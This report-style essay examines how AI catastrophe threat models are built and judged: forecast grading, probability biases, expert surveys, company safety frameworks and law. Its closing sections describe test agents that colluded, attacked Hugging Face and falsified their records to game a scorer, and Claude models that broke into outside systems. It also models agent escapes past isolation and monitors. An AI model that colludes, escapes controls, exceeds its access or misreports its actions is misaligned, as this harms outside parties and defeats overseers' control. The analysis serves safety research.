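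Barak provides another partial threat model that people can check. He thinks current models show "bounded misalignment", meaning that their failures stay related to the task. A model may cheat on a test of its code, but it doesn't pretend to write code while pursuing a hidden project. This matters because companies use AI models to monitor other models, and monitoring would fail if the models colluded. Evidence that two models had covered for each other would show that an important safeguard was weaker than people believed.

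*AI 2027* contains many dated predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, found in February 2026 that measurable progress was moving at about 65% of the predicted pace. In July they raised the figure to about 75%. In the scenario, AI goes from fully automating coding to superintelligence during 2027, 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, this transition would last from late 2027 to mid-2029, and at 75%, from about August 2027 to the end of 2028.

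AI 2027 made errors in both directions. It predicted that AI would solve 85% of the problems in a standard software test by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualized revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete was growing at 1.04 times the pace of the intended forecast, but at only 0.66 times the pace in the published graph, which contained an error.

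By November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI itself. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that on this measure reality is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a rapid speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect that in 2027 a company will probably be able to replace all its human researchers with AI.

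Because the forecasters had given their model numbers, they could tell that it had failed. Most other forecasters had also been too cautious. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared predictions with 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters, people with excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated AI the most, while leaders of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic.

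None of these grades covers the later part of the pathway. Revenue and test scores show how fast AI is advancing, but not whether a system like Agent-4 would deceive its developers, or whether it could kill people if it did. The record is therefore only weak evidence for the story's ending, though it is a good reason to take the dates seriously.

### Persuading the people who pay

Detailed scenarios can attract important readers. According to Rodriguez and Cox (2026), *AI 2027* has reached millions of people, including US Vice President JD Vance. But a long scenario may persuade mostly through its summary. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects that most people who discuss the *AI 2040* plan will never read it, and will reduce it to a few sentences such as "we should slow down AI development" and "we should make a deal with China". Coxon's posts also reached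 a very large audience, though they were short and described no pathway.

Attention to a threat doesn't fund defences against it, however, and computer security is a discouraging example. Security experts can describe attacks on hospitals and power companies in great detail, because many have already happened. Even so, Dubber and Lazar report that operators often fail to adopt basic protections, because of the cost or because they trust the defences they have. A convincing account of how an attack could happen also doesn't change the incentives that Barak points to. When software has a flaw, someone other than the developer often bears the cost, and many hospitals and city halls can't afford full-time security staff.

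A pathway is therefore not always needed to get people to pay, and it doesn't guarantee that they will. Still, it helps establish who should pay. If an attack would spread through flaws in a few widely used programs, a government can require their makers to fix the flaws instead of asking every hospital to defend itself. Someone like Cowen, who worries about giving the state more power, may also accept this narrow duty more readily than a general restriction on AI.

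### A disaster with no single cause

Barak accepts much of the critics' case. He wants restrictions on AI to be "narrowly tailored to address specific measurable risks", and distrusts broad restrictions based on hypothetical dangers. Yet he guesses that if advanced AI turns out badly, the result will most likely be what he calls a "hot mess", in which many problems combine and nobody can point to one event or cause. He compares it to the First World War, which no country intended to become a four-year global conflict.

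In his example, people blame AI for job losses, and opposition to data centres leads to a shortage of computing power. Terrorists then use AI in a serious but limited attack. The US government panics and keeps all new models from the public, so only the companies that make the most advanced AI and national security agencies can use it. China starts its own secret programme. Eventually one side believes it has a temporary advantage and is tempted to strike first.

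Measures against specific risks can help even if the expected disaster has no specific cause, but how much they help depends on how the problems combine. Imagine five independent problems, each with a 50% chance of occurring. If disaster requires all five, its probability is about 3.1%, and reducing the chance of one problem from 50% to 40% lowers that by a fifth, to 2.5%. If any three of the five are enough, the probability of disaster is 50%, and the same measure lowers it by less than a tenth, to about 46%, because other problems can take the place of the one it prevents.

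Barak's story also shows how a response to one danger can worsen another. The terrorist attack is a specific, measurable harm, and a government that considered only that harm might think its restriction had succeeded if no second attack followed. Barak would presumably object that keeping every new model from the public is the kind of broad restriction he opposes. But officials could foresee a secret race as a side effect only if they had considered how one might begin.

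He mainly recommends general measures that he expects to help in most of the bad futures he describes. He wants better technical safety, stronger defences against cyberattacks and pandemics, laws that limit how governments may use AI, and a wide distribution of its economic benefits. He doesn't rule out a verified pause.

### Endless demands and overfitted plans

A demand for detail can delay action indefinitely. Critics can find a flaw in any scenario and ask for another. Nobody can test a complete model of extinction against data, because the data would arrive too late. Alexander recalls that early in the COVID-19 pandemic, doctors took the lack of studies showing that the virus spread between people as a reason to believe it didn't. A fair demand for more detail would specify which decision the answer could change and how long that decision can wait.

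Recent changes in forecasts show how risky waiting could be. In February 2026, Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding was 2029, and Eli Lifland's was in the early 2030s. By November both thought AI would probably be able to replace human AI researchers during 2027. If the newer forecast is right, a government that had relied on the February dates and planned to study the problem for three years would still be studying it when that happened. The newer forecast may also be wrong, in either direction, which is a reason to take inexpensive measures early and keep refining the more expensive ones.

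The other danger is that policy fitted to one scenario will fail in others. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI Preparedness* warns European policymakers against betting heavily on a single outcome, and considers twenty policy options against the centre's five scenarios. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the British government's science office (GO-Science), builds five contrasting scenarios from six major uncertainties. It leaves British policy out of all of them so that officials can add a proposed measure to each and see what changes. For example, liability for AI developers does little once OpenBrain has built Agent-4, but it might work well in a future where progress slows and the main problem is companies selling unreliable products.

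## How added detail changes probability and belief

A detailed account of an AI catastrophe is easier to examine than a vague warning, but it is less likely to come true. Any future in which an AI system kills most people with a pathogen in 2030 is also a future in which AI kills most people, so the detailed event can't be the more probable of the two. This is the *conjunction rule*:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

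The probability of A and B together equals the probability of A alone only if B is certain to happen whenever A does. Any other added detail, such as a date, a weapon or the name of a company, lowers the chance that the whole story comes true, even though it often makes the story more believable.

### Stories that seem likelier than their parts

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman named Linda to 142 students at the University of British Columbia. Linda was 31, outspoken and very bright, and as a student she had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. The students had to choose whether Linda was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, 85% chose the second option. Tversky and Kahneman attributed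 this to people judging probability by resemblance, since Linda resembles a feminist much more than she resembles a bank teller.

To test whether the students had taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who was not a feminist, the researchers asked other students to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, and 82% still rated the feminist bank teller higher. The error was less common when students chose which statement to bet on for a $10 prize (56%), and among graduate students who had taken several statistics courses (36%). Doctors made the same error when judging medical cases. Given a patient with a blood clot in the lung, most ranked shortness of breath together with partial paralysis as more probable than partial paralysis alone. Across five such cases, doctors made the error 91% of the time.

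Stories about the future usually add detail by giving an event a cause. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman tested 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The geometric mean of their estimates was 0.14%. The others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two powers would suspend relations. Their mean was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Similarly, students estimated a 2.2% probability of a flood drowning more than 1,000 people somewhere in North America, but a 3.1% probability of a Californian earthquake causing such a flood.

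The Istanbul result has a more charitable explanation, because different people answered the two versions. Analysts who read about Poland may have realized that an invasion was a serious possibility, and would then also have given a higher figure if asked about a suspension of relations from any cause. Their colleagues' mistake would be that they hadn't thought of an invasion, rather than that they reasoned illogically. That explanation doesn't work for the Linda result, because the same students saw both statements.

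The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (1991) argues more broadly that most of these supposed errors don't violate probability theory. Part of the dispute is whether the theory applies to single events or only to frequencies, and the wording of the question makes a large difference. When Tversky and Kahneman asked what percentage of men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one, 65% of students gave a higher figure for the narrower group. When they asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, only 25% did. Human extinction is a single event, so a forecaster has no set of 100 cases to count and is less able to avoid the error this way.

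Motives have a similar effect. Students thought it more probable that a suspect had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police than that the suspect had killed an employee. Tversky and Kahneman found that a motive tends to raise the judged probability of an act when it explains the act, is fairly likely, and isn't obvious beforehand. A story in which an AI system removes people because they are in the way of its factories supplies such a motive. Sceptics of loss of control are right to want an argument for that motive, but readers should check whether the argument makes it more probable or only easier to picture.

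Eliezer Yudkowsky applied the lesson to predictions about technology in *Conjunction Fallacy*, where he asks readers how many details their favourite futurist adds. He later declined to rest the case for extinction on any particular route, which is consistent with that advice.

### Imagining an event

*The simulation heuristic* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1982) argues that people often judge how likely an event is by simulating it mentally. If the simulation runs easily to the end, the event seems probable. People can also recall examples of familiar events such as house fires, but nobody has seen a superintelligence, so anyone judging the danger from one depends heavily on what they can imagine.

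This can mislead people in both directions. A reader who has just followed a well-written story may overrate its probability, while someone who tries to imagine how AI could kill everyone and gets stuck may conclude that it couldn't. AI Futures Project names the heuristic as a risk of its own method, which is partly why it aims to write many scenarios with different starting conditions.

Tversky and Kahneman also warned that scenarios make a plan look too likely to succeed. The sequence of likely steps that leads to success is easy to imagine, but the plan can also fail in many ways that are each unlikely. This applies both to plans for preventing a catastrophe and to an AI system's plan for causing one. If a treaty depends on ten things going right, its supporters can easily picture all ten and overlook the many small ways it could fail.

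### Lists that raise judged probability

Detail has a different effect when it takes the form of a list of alternatives. "AI kills everyone" and "AI kills everyone with pathogens, by taking over weapons, by crowding out farmland, or by some other means" describe the same event, so they must have the same probability. People tend to judge the list more probable. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, call this *unpacking* and explain it by proposing that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events rather than to the events.

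*Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995) showed the effect in doctors. The researchers gave 59 hospital doctors at Stanford the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Half estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", which received 50% on average. The others had a longer list that also named three other diagnoses, including appendicitis. Those three and "none of the above" received 69% in total, although together they covered the same possibilities as "none of the above" on the short list. The average for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

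In Tel Aviv, 52 doctors read about a man who had suffered a heart attack. Each doctor estimated the probability of only one of four outcomes: that he would die in hospital, that he would be discharged but die within a year, that he would live for between one and ten years, or that he would live for more than ten years. Exactly one of these must happen, so the average estimates for the four outcomes should have added up to 100%. They were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%, and each was higher than the frequency in published studies.

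Unpacking can also change what people do. Redelmeier and colleagues told medical students about a woman with a fever and a headache, and mentioned either one possible diagnosis or five. A brain scan was recommended by 20% of the students given one diagnosis and 32% of those given five, although the patient's symptoms were the same. An official who reads a list of ways AI could cause a disaster may likewise favour more precautions without having learned anything new. But the list may also correct an underestimate, if the official had overlooked some of those dangers. The studies can't show whether the estimate made with or without the list is closer to the truth for an event that has never happened.

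Good outcomes can be unpacked too. AI progress could stall, alignment could turn out to be manageable, governments could agree on a pause, or a failed takeover could alarm people into acting in time. Redelmeier and colleagues advise doctors to compare possibilities at similar levels of detail instead of comparing one specific possibility with all the others combined. A reader who has seen five routes to catastrophe should therefore ask for five routes to safety before estimating the probability of catastrophe.

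### Ten steps and twenty pathways

Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if all the earlier ones have happened. The chance that the whole story comes true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.11

or about 11%, though a reader who finds every step likely may well think the story likely too. Small errors in the steps also matter a great deal. If each step has a 90% chance, the story has a 35% chance, and if each has 70%, the story has 3%.

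Now suppose there are twenty separate pathways to catastrophe, each with a 1% chance and independent of the rest. The chance that at least one of them happens is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

or about 18%. Someone could examine all twenty, correctly judge each to be very unlikely, and still face a danger of almost one in five.

Correlation moves the two results in opposite directions. In the table, 80% is the chance of each step without assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

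| How the events are related | Ten steps at 80%: chance that all happen | Twenty pathways at 1%: chance that at least one happens |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 11% | 18% |
| Partly linked by a shared cause | 31% | 9% |
| All happen together or not at all | 80% | 1% |

The steps' shared cause could be how quickly governments and companies react. In the table, they are equally likely to react slowly, which makes each step 95% likely, or quickly, which makes each step 65% likely. Each step still has an 80% chance overall, but the chance of the whole story nearly triples, because if several steps have happened, people are probably reacting slowly, which makes the remaining steps more likely. Earlier steps can also make later ones less likely. If the first five alarm people enough to lower the chance of each later step to 50%, the story's chance falls to about 1%.

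The pathways' shared cause could be that someone builds a superintelligence. In the table, this has a 10% chance, and each pathway has a 10% chance if someone builds one and no chance if no one does. The total is lower than 18% because the pathways now tend to occur in the same futures.

In these examples, refuting one pathway barely changes the total. If a critic proves that one of the twenty independent pathways is impossible, the total falls from 18.2% to 17.4%. In the linked example, it falls from 8.8% to 8.6%. Pinker's attack on the ending of *AI 2027* could be entirely right and still leave the danger almost unchanged. Refuting an assumption that many pathways share lowers the total much more. If nobody can build a superintelligence, the total in the linked example falls to zero. In the independent example, the refuted pathway may rest on a flawed assumption that the others also make.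 If a reader then halves the probability of each remaining pathway, the total falls to 9%.

People who compile such lists may be tempted to add entries because each one raises the total, but five versions of the same cyberattack are not five independent pathways. Unpacking may also have inflated the 1% figures. If it inflated them as much as it did the Tel Aviv doctors' estimates, dividing each by 1.64 would lower the total from 18% to between 11% and 12%. Sceptics can make a story seem less likely by dividing it into more and more steps and giving each a probability of 80%, without asking how likely each step would be once the earlier ones had happened. Carlsmith's report avoided this by making each of its six claims conditional on the ones before it.

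### Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk. Researchers at MIT FutureTech and the University of Queensland ran the survey between September and November 2025 using the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and can then revise their answers. The experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, dividing 100 points for each risk among five levels of harm over the next five years. The highest level, catastrophe, meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things such as democracy.

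The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organizations and governments added no new protections. They also estimated the chances if both made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

| Risk | No new protections | Pragmatic efforts |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
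| Competition between developers | 16.6% | 7% |

Taken at face value, these figures imply only that the chance of one or more catastrophes is at least 21.5%, the highest figure for any single risk. They shouldn't be combined as if the risks were independent. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would make at least one catastrophe 85% likely, but Saeri and colleagues point out that they didn't ask about the combined probability and that the outcomes are probably correlated. Some risks also overlap, since an AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both dangerous capabilities and weapons.

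The definition of catastrophe is also much broader than extinction. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005, so a series of cyberattacks that did comparable damage could qualify without killing anyone. The experts judged 24 separate descriptions, some listing many ways to cause harm, and this unpacking may have raised their figures. Many had volunteered or accepted an invitation, so they may have been more worried than other experts.

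The survey is better evidence for which risks these experts consider most serious than for how likely a catastrophe is. A government can't tell from the ranking which measures to adopt, since the researchers didn't ask which ones would work. Saeri and colleagues also note that experts may have had different pathways in mind when they rated the same risk. Two people who both answer 20% could therefore want opposite policies.

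AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting have given very different estimates of the risk of extinction from AI. In 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters for a tournament on threats to humanity. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. A reader might try to decide which group to trust by checking their shorter-term predictions.

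Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports such a check on the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers by then. Superforecasters and domain experts had both underestimated AI progress, superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and domain experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the outcomes that occurred, and domain experts 24.6%. But across all subjects the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters did no better than a rule that assumed nothing would change.

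Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of existential risk. The superforecasters' errors are a reason to discount their low estimates to the extent that they depended on expecting slow progress. The errors don't show that the experts were right about what a more capable AI would do, because none of the 38 questions tested that.

*Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% to 20% in August 2026, but told CNN that anyone who estimates such a probability is "really just making a wild guess". In the same article, the AI researcher Yann LeCun calls such a catastrophe "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust", while the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the risk at 99.99%. Not everyone who gives a figure means extinction. Hubinger's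 figure of more than 10% is the same kind of estimate. These estimates show that well-informed people take the danger seriously, which may be enough to justify a modest precaution, but they are too rough to support a decision that depends on whether the risk is 10% or 20%.

Paul Christiano once explained why so few researchers write detailed stories. In November 2026, he told the audience at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto that there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia. He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. He gave a timeframe and part of a pathway, but "high" could mean 10% or 60%.

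Even if we put a number on Christiano's forecast, events might not settle whether he was right. Suppose he meant 30%, a sceptic says 1%, and an observer finds them equally credible. If three years pass without a takeover, the observer should favour the sceptic by only about 59 to 41, because Christiano also thought no takeover was more likely than not. Researchers can learn more, and sooner, by measuring how often models game their grading and whether better training reduces it.

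### Whether pathways narrow disagreement

If people disagree because they imagine different futures, describing those futures might bring their estimates closer. The closest test of this idea so far had disappointing results. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. The concerned participants, all domain experts, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two groups discussed their reasons and looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds most.

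Neither group moved much toward the other. One of the best questions they found was whether independent evaluators would conclude that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Many loss-of-control pathways include this step, yet the participants expected the answer to narrow their 20-point gap by only about one percentage point. Their forecasts were much closer for a broader set of terrible outcomes over the next thousand years, at about 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the concerned. Much of their disagreement was therefore about how soon AI could do such damage, which a list of ways it might do so wouldn't resolve.

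The experiment didn't compare people who wrote out full pathways with people who didn't, so it can't rule out that writing them would help. But the research on unpacking suggests writing them could also widen disagreement. If worried participants list routes to disaster while sceptics list obstacles, each group's list may strengthen its original view. A fairer test would have everyone write both lists in equal detail.

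Pathways can be useful even when they don't change anyone's overall estimate of the danger. The central question in Buterin and Kokotajlo's exchange was whether anyone would build trustworthy AI advisers in time. A government can fund work on such advisers without deciding whose estimate is better.

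## Threat modelling in company practice and law

Companies that build advanced AI models write threat models and use them to decide which abilities to test for and which safeguards to add. Many publish the results in a *safety framework*, a document that explains how the company will assess and limit catastrophic risks. European and Californian law now require parts of this work. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems, which provides some evidence of how well threat modelling works in practice.

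### From a feared outcome to a safeguard

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is a good example of the procedure. The company first chooses which outcomes to prevent. OpenAI concentrates on "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. It tracks an area of ability only if the risk meets five criteria:

- someone can identify a causal pathway to severe harm
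- tests can measure the ability
- a plausible threat model leads to harm on that scale
- people could not already cause the harm with the tools of 2021
- the harm would be immediate, or nobody could remedy it

In April 2025, three areas met these criteria: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. OpenAI instead put a model's ability to copy itself, acquire resources and resist shutdown on a list for further research, because it considered the threat models for it "not yet sufficiently mature". A company that follows this procedure therefore prepares less for dangers it can't yet describe.

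Biological weapons illustrate the remaining steps. Specialists describe who might cause the harm and how. In one of OpenAI's scenarios, a person with only basic technical training tries to make a known biological threat. Experts divide the work into five stages, from the first idea to release, and can then look for the stages where AI would help most. A model could add a lot of danger if it solves a problem that usually stops novices, but it adds little if it only repeats what they could find with a search engine.

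OpenAI then tests whether a model can supply sensitive information at each stage, including help with laboratory problems. To find out what a determined attacker could get from the model, it tests a version that rarely refuses, at the strongest available settings.

OpenAI compares the results with two capability thresholds. A model reaches the "High" threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat. It reaches "Critical" if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole process without human involvement. Models at either threshold need safeguards before release, and those at Critical also need them during development. OpenAI promised to halt further development of a model that reaches Critical until it had specified the safeguards for Critical models.

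To choose safeguards, OpenAI's staff list the ways the harm could happen after release. They match each with a safeguard, a way to measure whether it works, and a standard it must meet. Against a malicious novice, for instance, OpenAI could train the model to refuse, monitor how customers use it, or limit access to trusted people. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, and executives decide. OpenAI also promises to revise its choice of areas when it learns something significant.

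### Adding probabilities

A model can pass a threshold without anyone knowing how likely it is to cause harm. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, argue that a test score is only an input to an estimate of risk. The score doesn't measure how many people would try to misuse the model or how well their targets could defend themselves. They define *risk modelling* as both mapping the pathways from a hazard to a harm and estimating how likely and how severe each one is.

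An event tree does both, with branches for whether each defence works. Suppose that agents in a company's tests try to reach the internet 1,000 times a year. The isolation fails in 1% of attempts. A monitor then misses 10% of the escapes, and when it does raise an alert, staff fail to act in time in 20% of cases. The chance that an attempt ends in an escape that nobody stops is

0.01 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.0028

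or 2.8 escapes a year. Without the monitor there would be ten. If the company halved the rate at which staff fail to respond, the figure would fall to 1.9, slightly better than the 2.0 it would achieve with a perfect monitor. A written scenario could identify both weaknesses, but the company needs the numbers to see which improvement does more.

A fault tree works backwards from the harm. Agents can damage an outside company only if they have a route to it *and* nobody stops them. The route can exist because the agents found a flaw *or* because staff connected the test machine by mistake. Analysts multiply probabilities where all the conditions must hold, and in effect add them where any one is enough. Both calculations can be badly wrong if the events are linked. For example, if an agent that escapes can tell the others how, a single failure of isolation could release hundreds of them.

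American nuclear regulators combined the two kinds of tree in a large reactor safety study in 1975. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, explain why the method is hard to apply to AI. It assumes that engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail, but a general-purpose model works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the error. A *Bayesian network* represents how each event changes the probability of others, so it can account for links between steps, and analysts can update it with evidence from tests and incidents. But large networks are hard to compute, and experts struggle to supply reliable probabilities for them.

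Jackson and colleagues draw on a workshop with 22 experts to list unanswered questions in five areas: how to structure a risk model, how many dangers it should cover and in how much detail, how to combine test results with expert judgment, how to check the model against reality, and who should build, audit and maintain it. They don't try to answer these questions. Specialists still disagree about these choices, and any probability that a company now gives for an AI catastrophe depends on them.

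Touzet and colleagues also looked at five other fields, including nuclear power, aviation and finance, and found that all five combine estimates of probability with firm guarantees against the worst events. AI developers can't yet give such guarantees about how a model will behave, because they train it instead of designing its parts. They may come closer to giving them for the machines the model runs on, since an engineer can check whether a test machine is connected to the internet without understanding the model.

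### How good the companies' frameworks are

In December 2025, Stelling, Murray and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI compared 12 companies' safety frameworks with the practices of industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored each framework on 65 criteria. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that adopted the best practice found in the 12 frameworks on every criterion would have scored 54%.

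Meta scored highest on risk modelling, at 41%, followed by xAI at 31%. Meta had published a scenario for each outcome it wants to prevent, such as the automated takeover of a well-protected corporate network. xAI had described a biological or chemical attack in five steps. None of the companies published probabilities or severity scores for its scenarios. The criteria let companies leave dangerous information out of the scenarios they publish, so concern about information hazards doesn't explain the low scores.

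Good threat models did not always come with good safeguards. xAI ranked second for risk modelling but last for measures to reduce risk, where it scored 5%. Amazon scored 11% for identifying risks but got the highest score, 74%, for describing how it protects its models from theft. Ordinary computer security doesn't require a detailed account of an AI catastrophe, and a company that has such an account can still fail to act on it.

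Among the safeguards, protection against loss of control scored lowest, with a median of 6%. Cohere had excluded risks from autonomous AI, partly because studies of them were "often lacking clear theoretical threat models". Critics of vague warnings make a similar complaint, but Cohere used it as a reason not to prepare. Almost no company had a process for discovering kinds of risk it had not already listed.

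These scores measure what companies promise in one document, and a company may do more or less than it promises. Stelling and colleagues concede that scoring involves judgment and disclose that SaferAI helped to write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Their finding that the promises are vague is easier to check than the exact percentages. Most companies, for example, set thresholds with phrases such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help is meaningful.

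*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) is an attempt to supply some of the missing detail. It covers six dangers, including cyberattacks and both sudden and gradual loss of control, and traces a pathway for each from hazard to event to consequences. It also classifies the dangers along seven dimensions, such as whether anyone intends the harm and whether one AI agent or several are involved.

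Targeted measures can be based on the pathways and broader ones on the dimensions. For example, someone who knew only that a danger involved several agents could still start by mapping how the agents interact. Some of the classifications are doubtful. Chin treats the harm from biological and nuclear weapons as mostly confined to those directly involved, although such weapons could kill millions of bystanders.

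### What the law requires

The European Union goes furthest in requiring threat models. Under the AI Act, developers of the most advanced models must assess and reduce systemic risks, and they can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. The Code lists four risks that signatories must consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For each risk they identify, signatories must write scenarios, model how the harm could arise, and estimate its probability and severity, though not necessarily in numbers. The Code defines risk modelling as "a structured process aimed at specifying pathways" (quoted in Chin). Signatories must use methods that are at least "state of the art", but Jackson and colleagues point out that the Code doesn't define the term and that experts don't agree on which methods qualify.

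California's SB 53 requires less detail in the frameworks that large developers must publish. The law itself contains a coarse threat model, which covers foreseeable risks that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must involve a model giving expert help with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. Developers must explain how they assess whether a model could cause such an incident, but they don't have to provide scenarios or probabilities. New York's law is similar.

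California can fine a developer up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The penalty may also encourage vague commitments, because it is harder to show that a company failed to "consider" a safeguard than that it failed to install one. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules.

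### The attack on Hugging Face

Two months later, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration in the OpenAI* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), the intrusion lasted roughly two and a half days, and the agents gained access to five customer datasets.

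The agents were apparently trying to pass the test. Hugging Face thought they were looking for the answers. METR's investigators, working with a researcher from the nonprofit Redwood Research, concluded that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked. Many had been given tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. They could already produce the required answer by cheating, but worked on the assumption that the scorer would check how they had obtained it. It did not, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

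Many agents recognized that the attack was outside their task, and some refused to take part. But among 533 agents that had already been using the message board for some hours, more than 90% quickly joined in. Other agents tried to falsify the records of what they had done. Where METR found a stated reason, it was to deceive the automated scorer, not people.

METR's account has limits. Its team spent only six days at OpenAI, relied heavily on AI to read the records, and didn't assess OpenAI's safeguards. OpenAI was also allowed to remove confidential information, though METR says it removed nothing else important to the conclusions. The incident is still evidence about why a capable system would act against people at all, which is a disputed step in loss-of-control pathways. The agents weren't trying to harm anyone, but they gathered unauthorized access and tools in pursuit of a good score.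 The incident doesn't show that they would have killed people if that had helped.

### What OpenAI had anticipated

In its 2025 framework, OpenAI warned that a model able to bypass "sandboxing or monitoring services" could undermine the company's ability to control every other risk. Sandboxing means running software in an isolated environment. The framework also listed deception and collusion among the ways a model might defeat safeguards.

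The framework was less useful on where this might happen. At the High level for cyberattacks, it required safeguards against misaligned models for "large-scale internal deployment", which didn't clearly include tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) explains that the company had concentrated its monitoring on models in use by staff and on its most advanced reinforcement learning, which it considered the riskiest work. It had not monitored every test in which a model could use tools.

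In terms of the decision rule, OpenAI's testing for misuse reduced the risk from misuse but increased the risk of loss of control. To learn what an attacker could do with a model, OpenAI had switched off safeguards and let some agents work for far longer than a customer's could. Those conditions are good for measuring ability, but they are also the ones in which a misaligned model can do the most damage.

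The wording of the thresholds also caused disputes. Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*, reports that outside experts accused OpenAI in February of skipping its misalignment safeguards for an earlier model. OpenAI replied that these applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods. After the attack, several experts thought the models had reached the Critical threshold, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. One of them noted that the definition refers to flaws "of all severity levels", which leaves it arguable whether these attacks qualified.

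OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold. In August it announced that it would revise the framework. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* notes that the company had dissolved the team responsible for the framework in July.

### Anthropic's incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a different pathway from OpenAI's. Staff told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected the test to the internet. The models discounted evidence that the systems were real and recklessly continued. Anthropic judged this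 behaviour misaligned but found no attempt to hide it.

A threat model about agents that conspire to escape would not have covered these cases, because human error had already given the models a way out. A fault tree that started from the harm could have included both conspiracy and human error. It would also have shown that checking before each test that the machines could not reach outside systems would help against both.

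### What a better threat model would have changed

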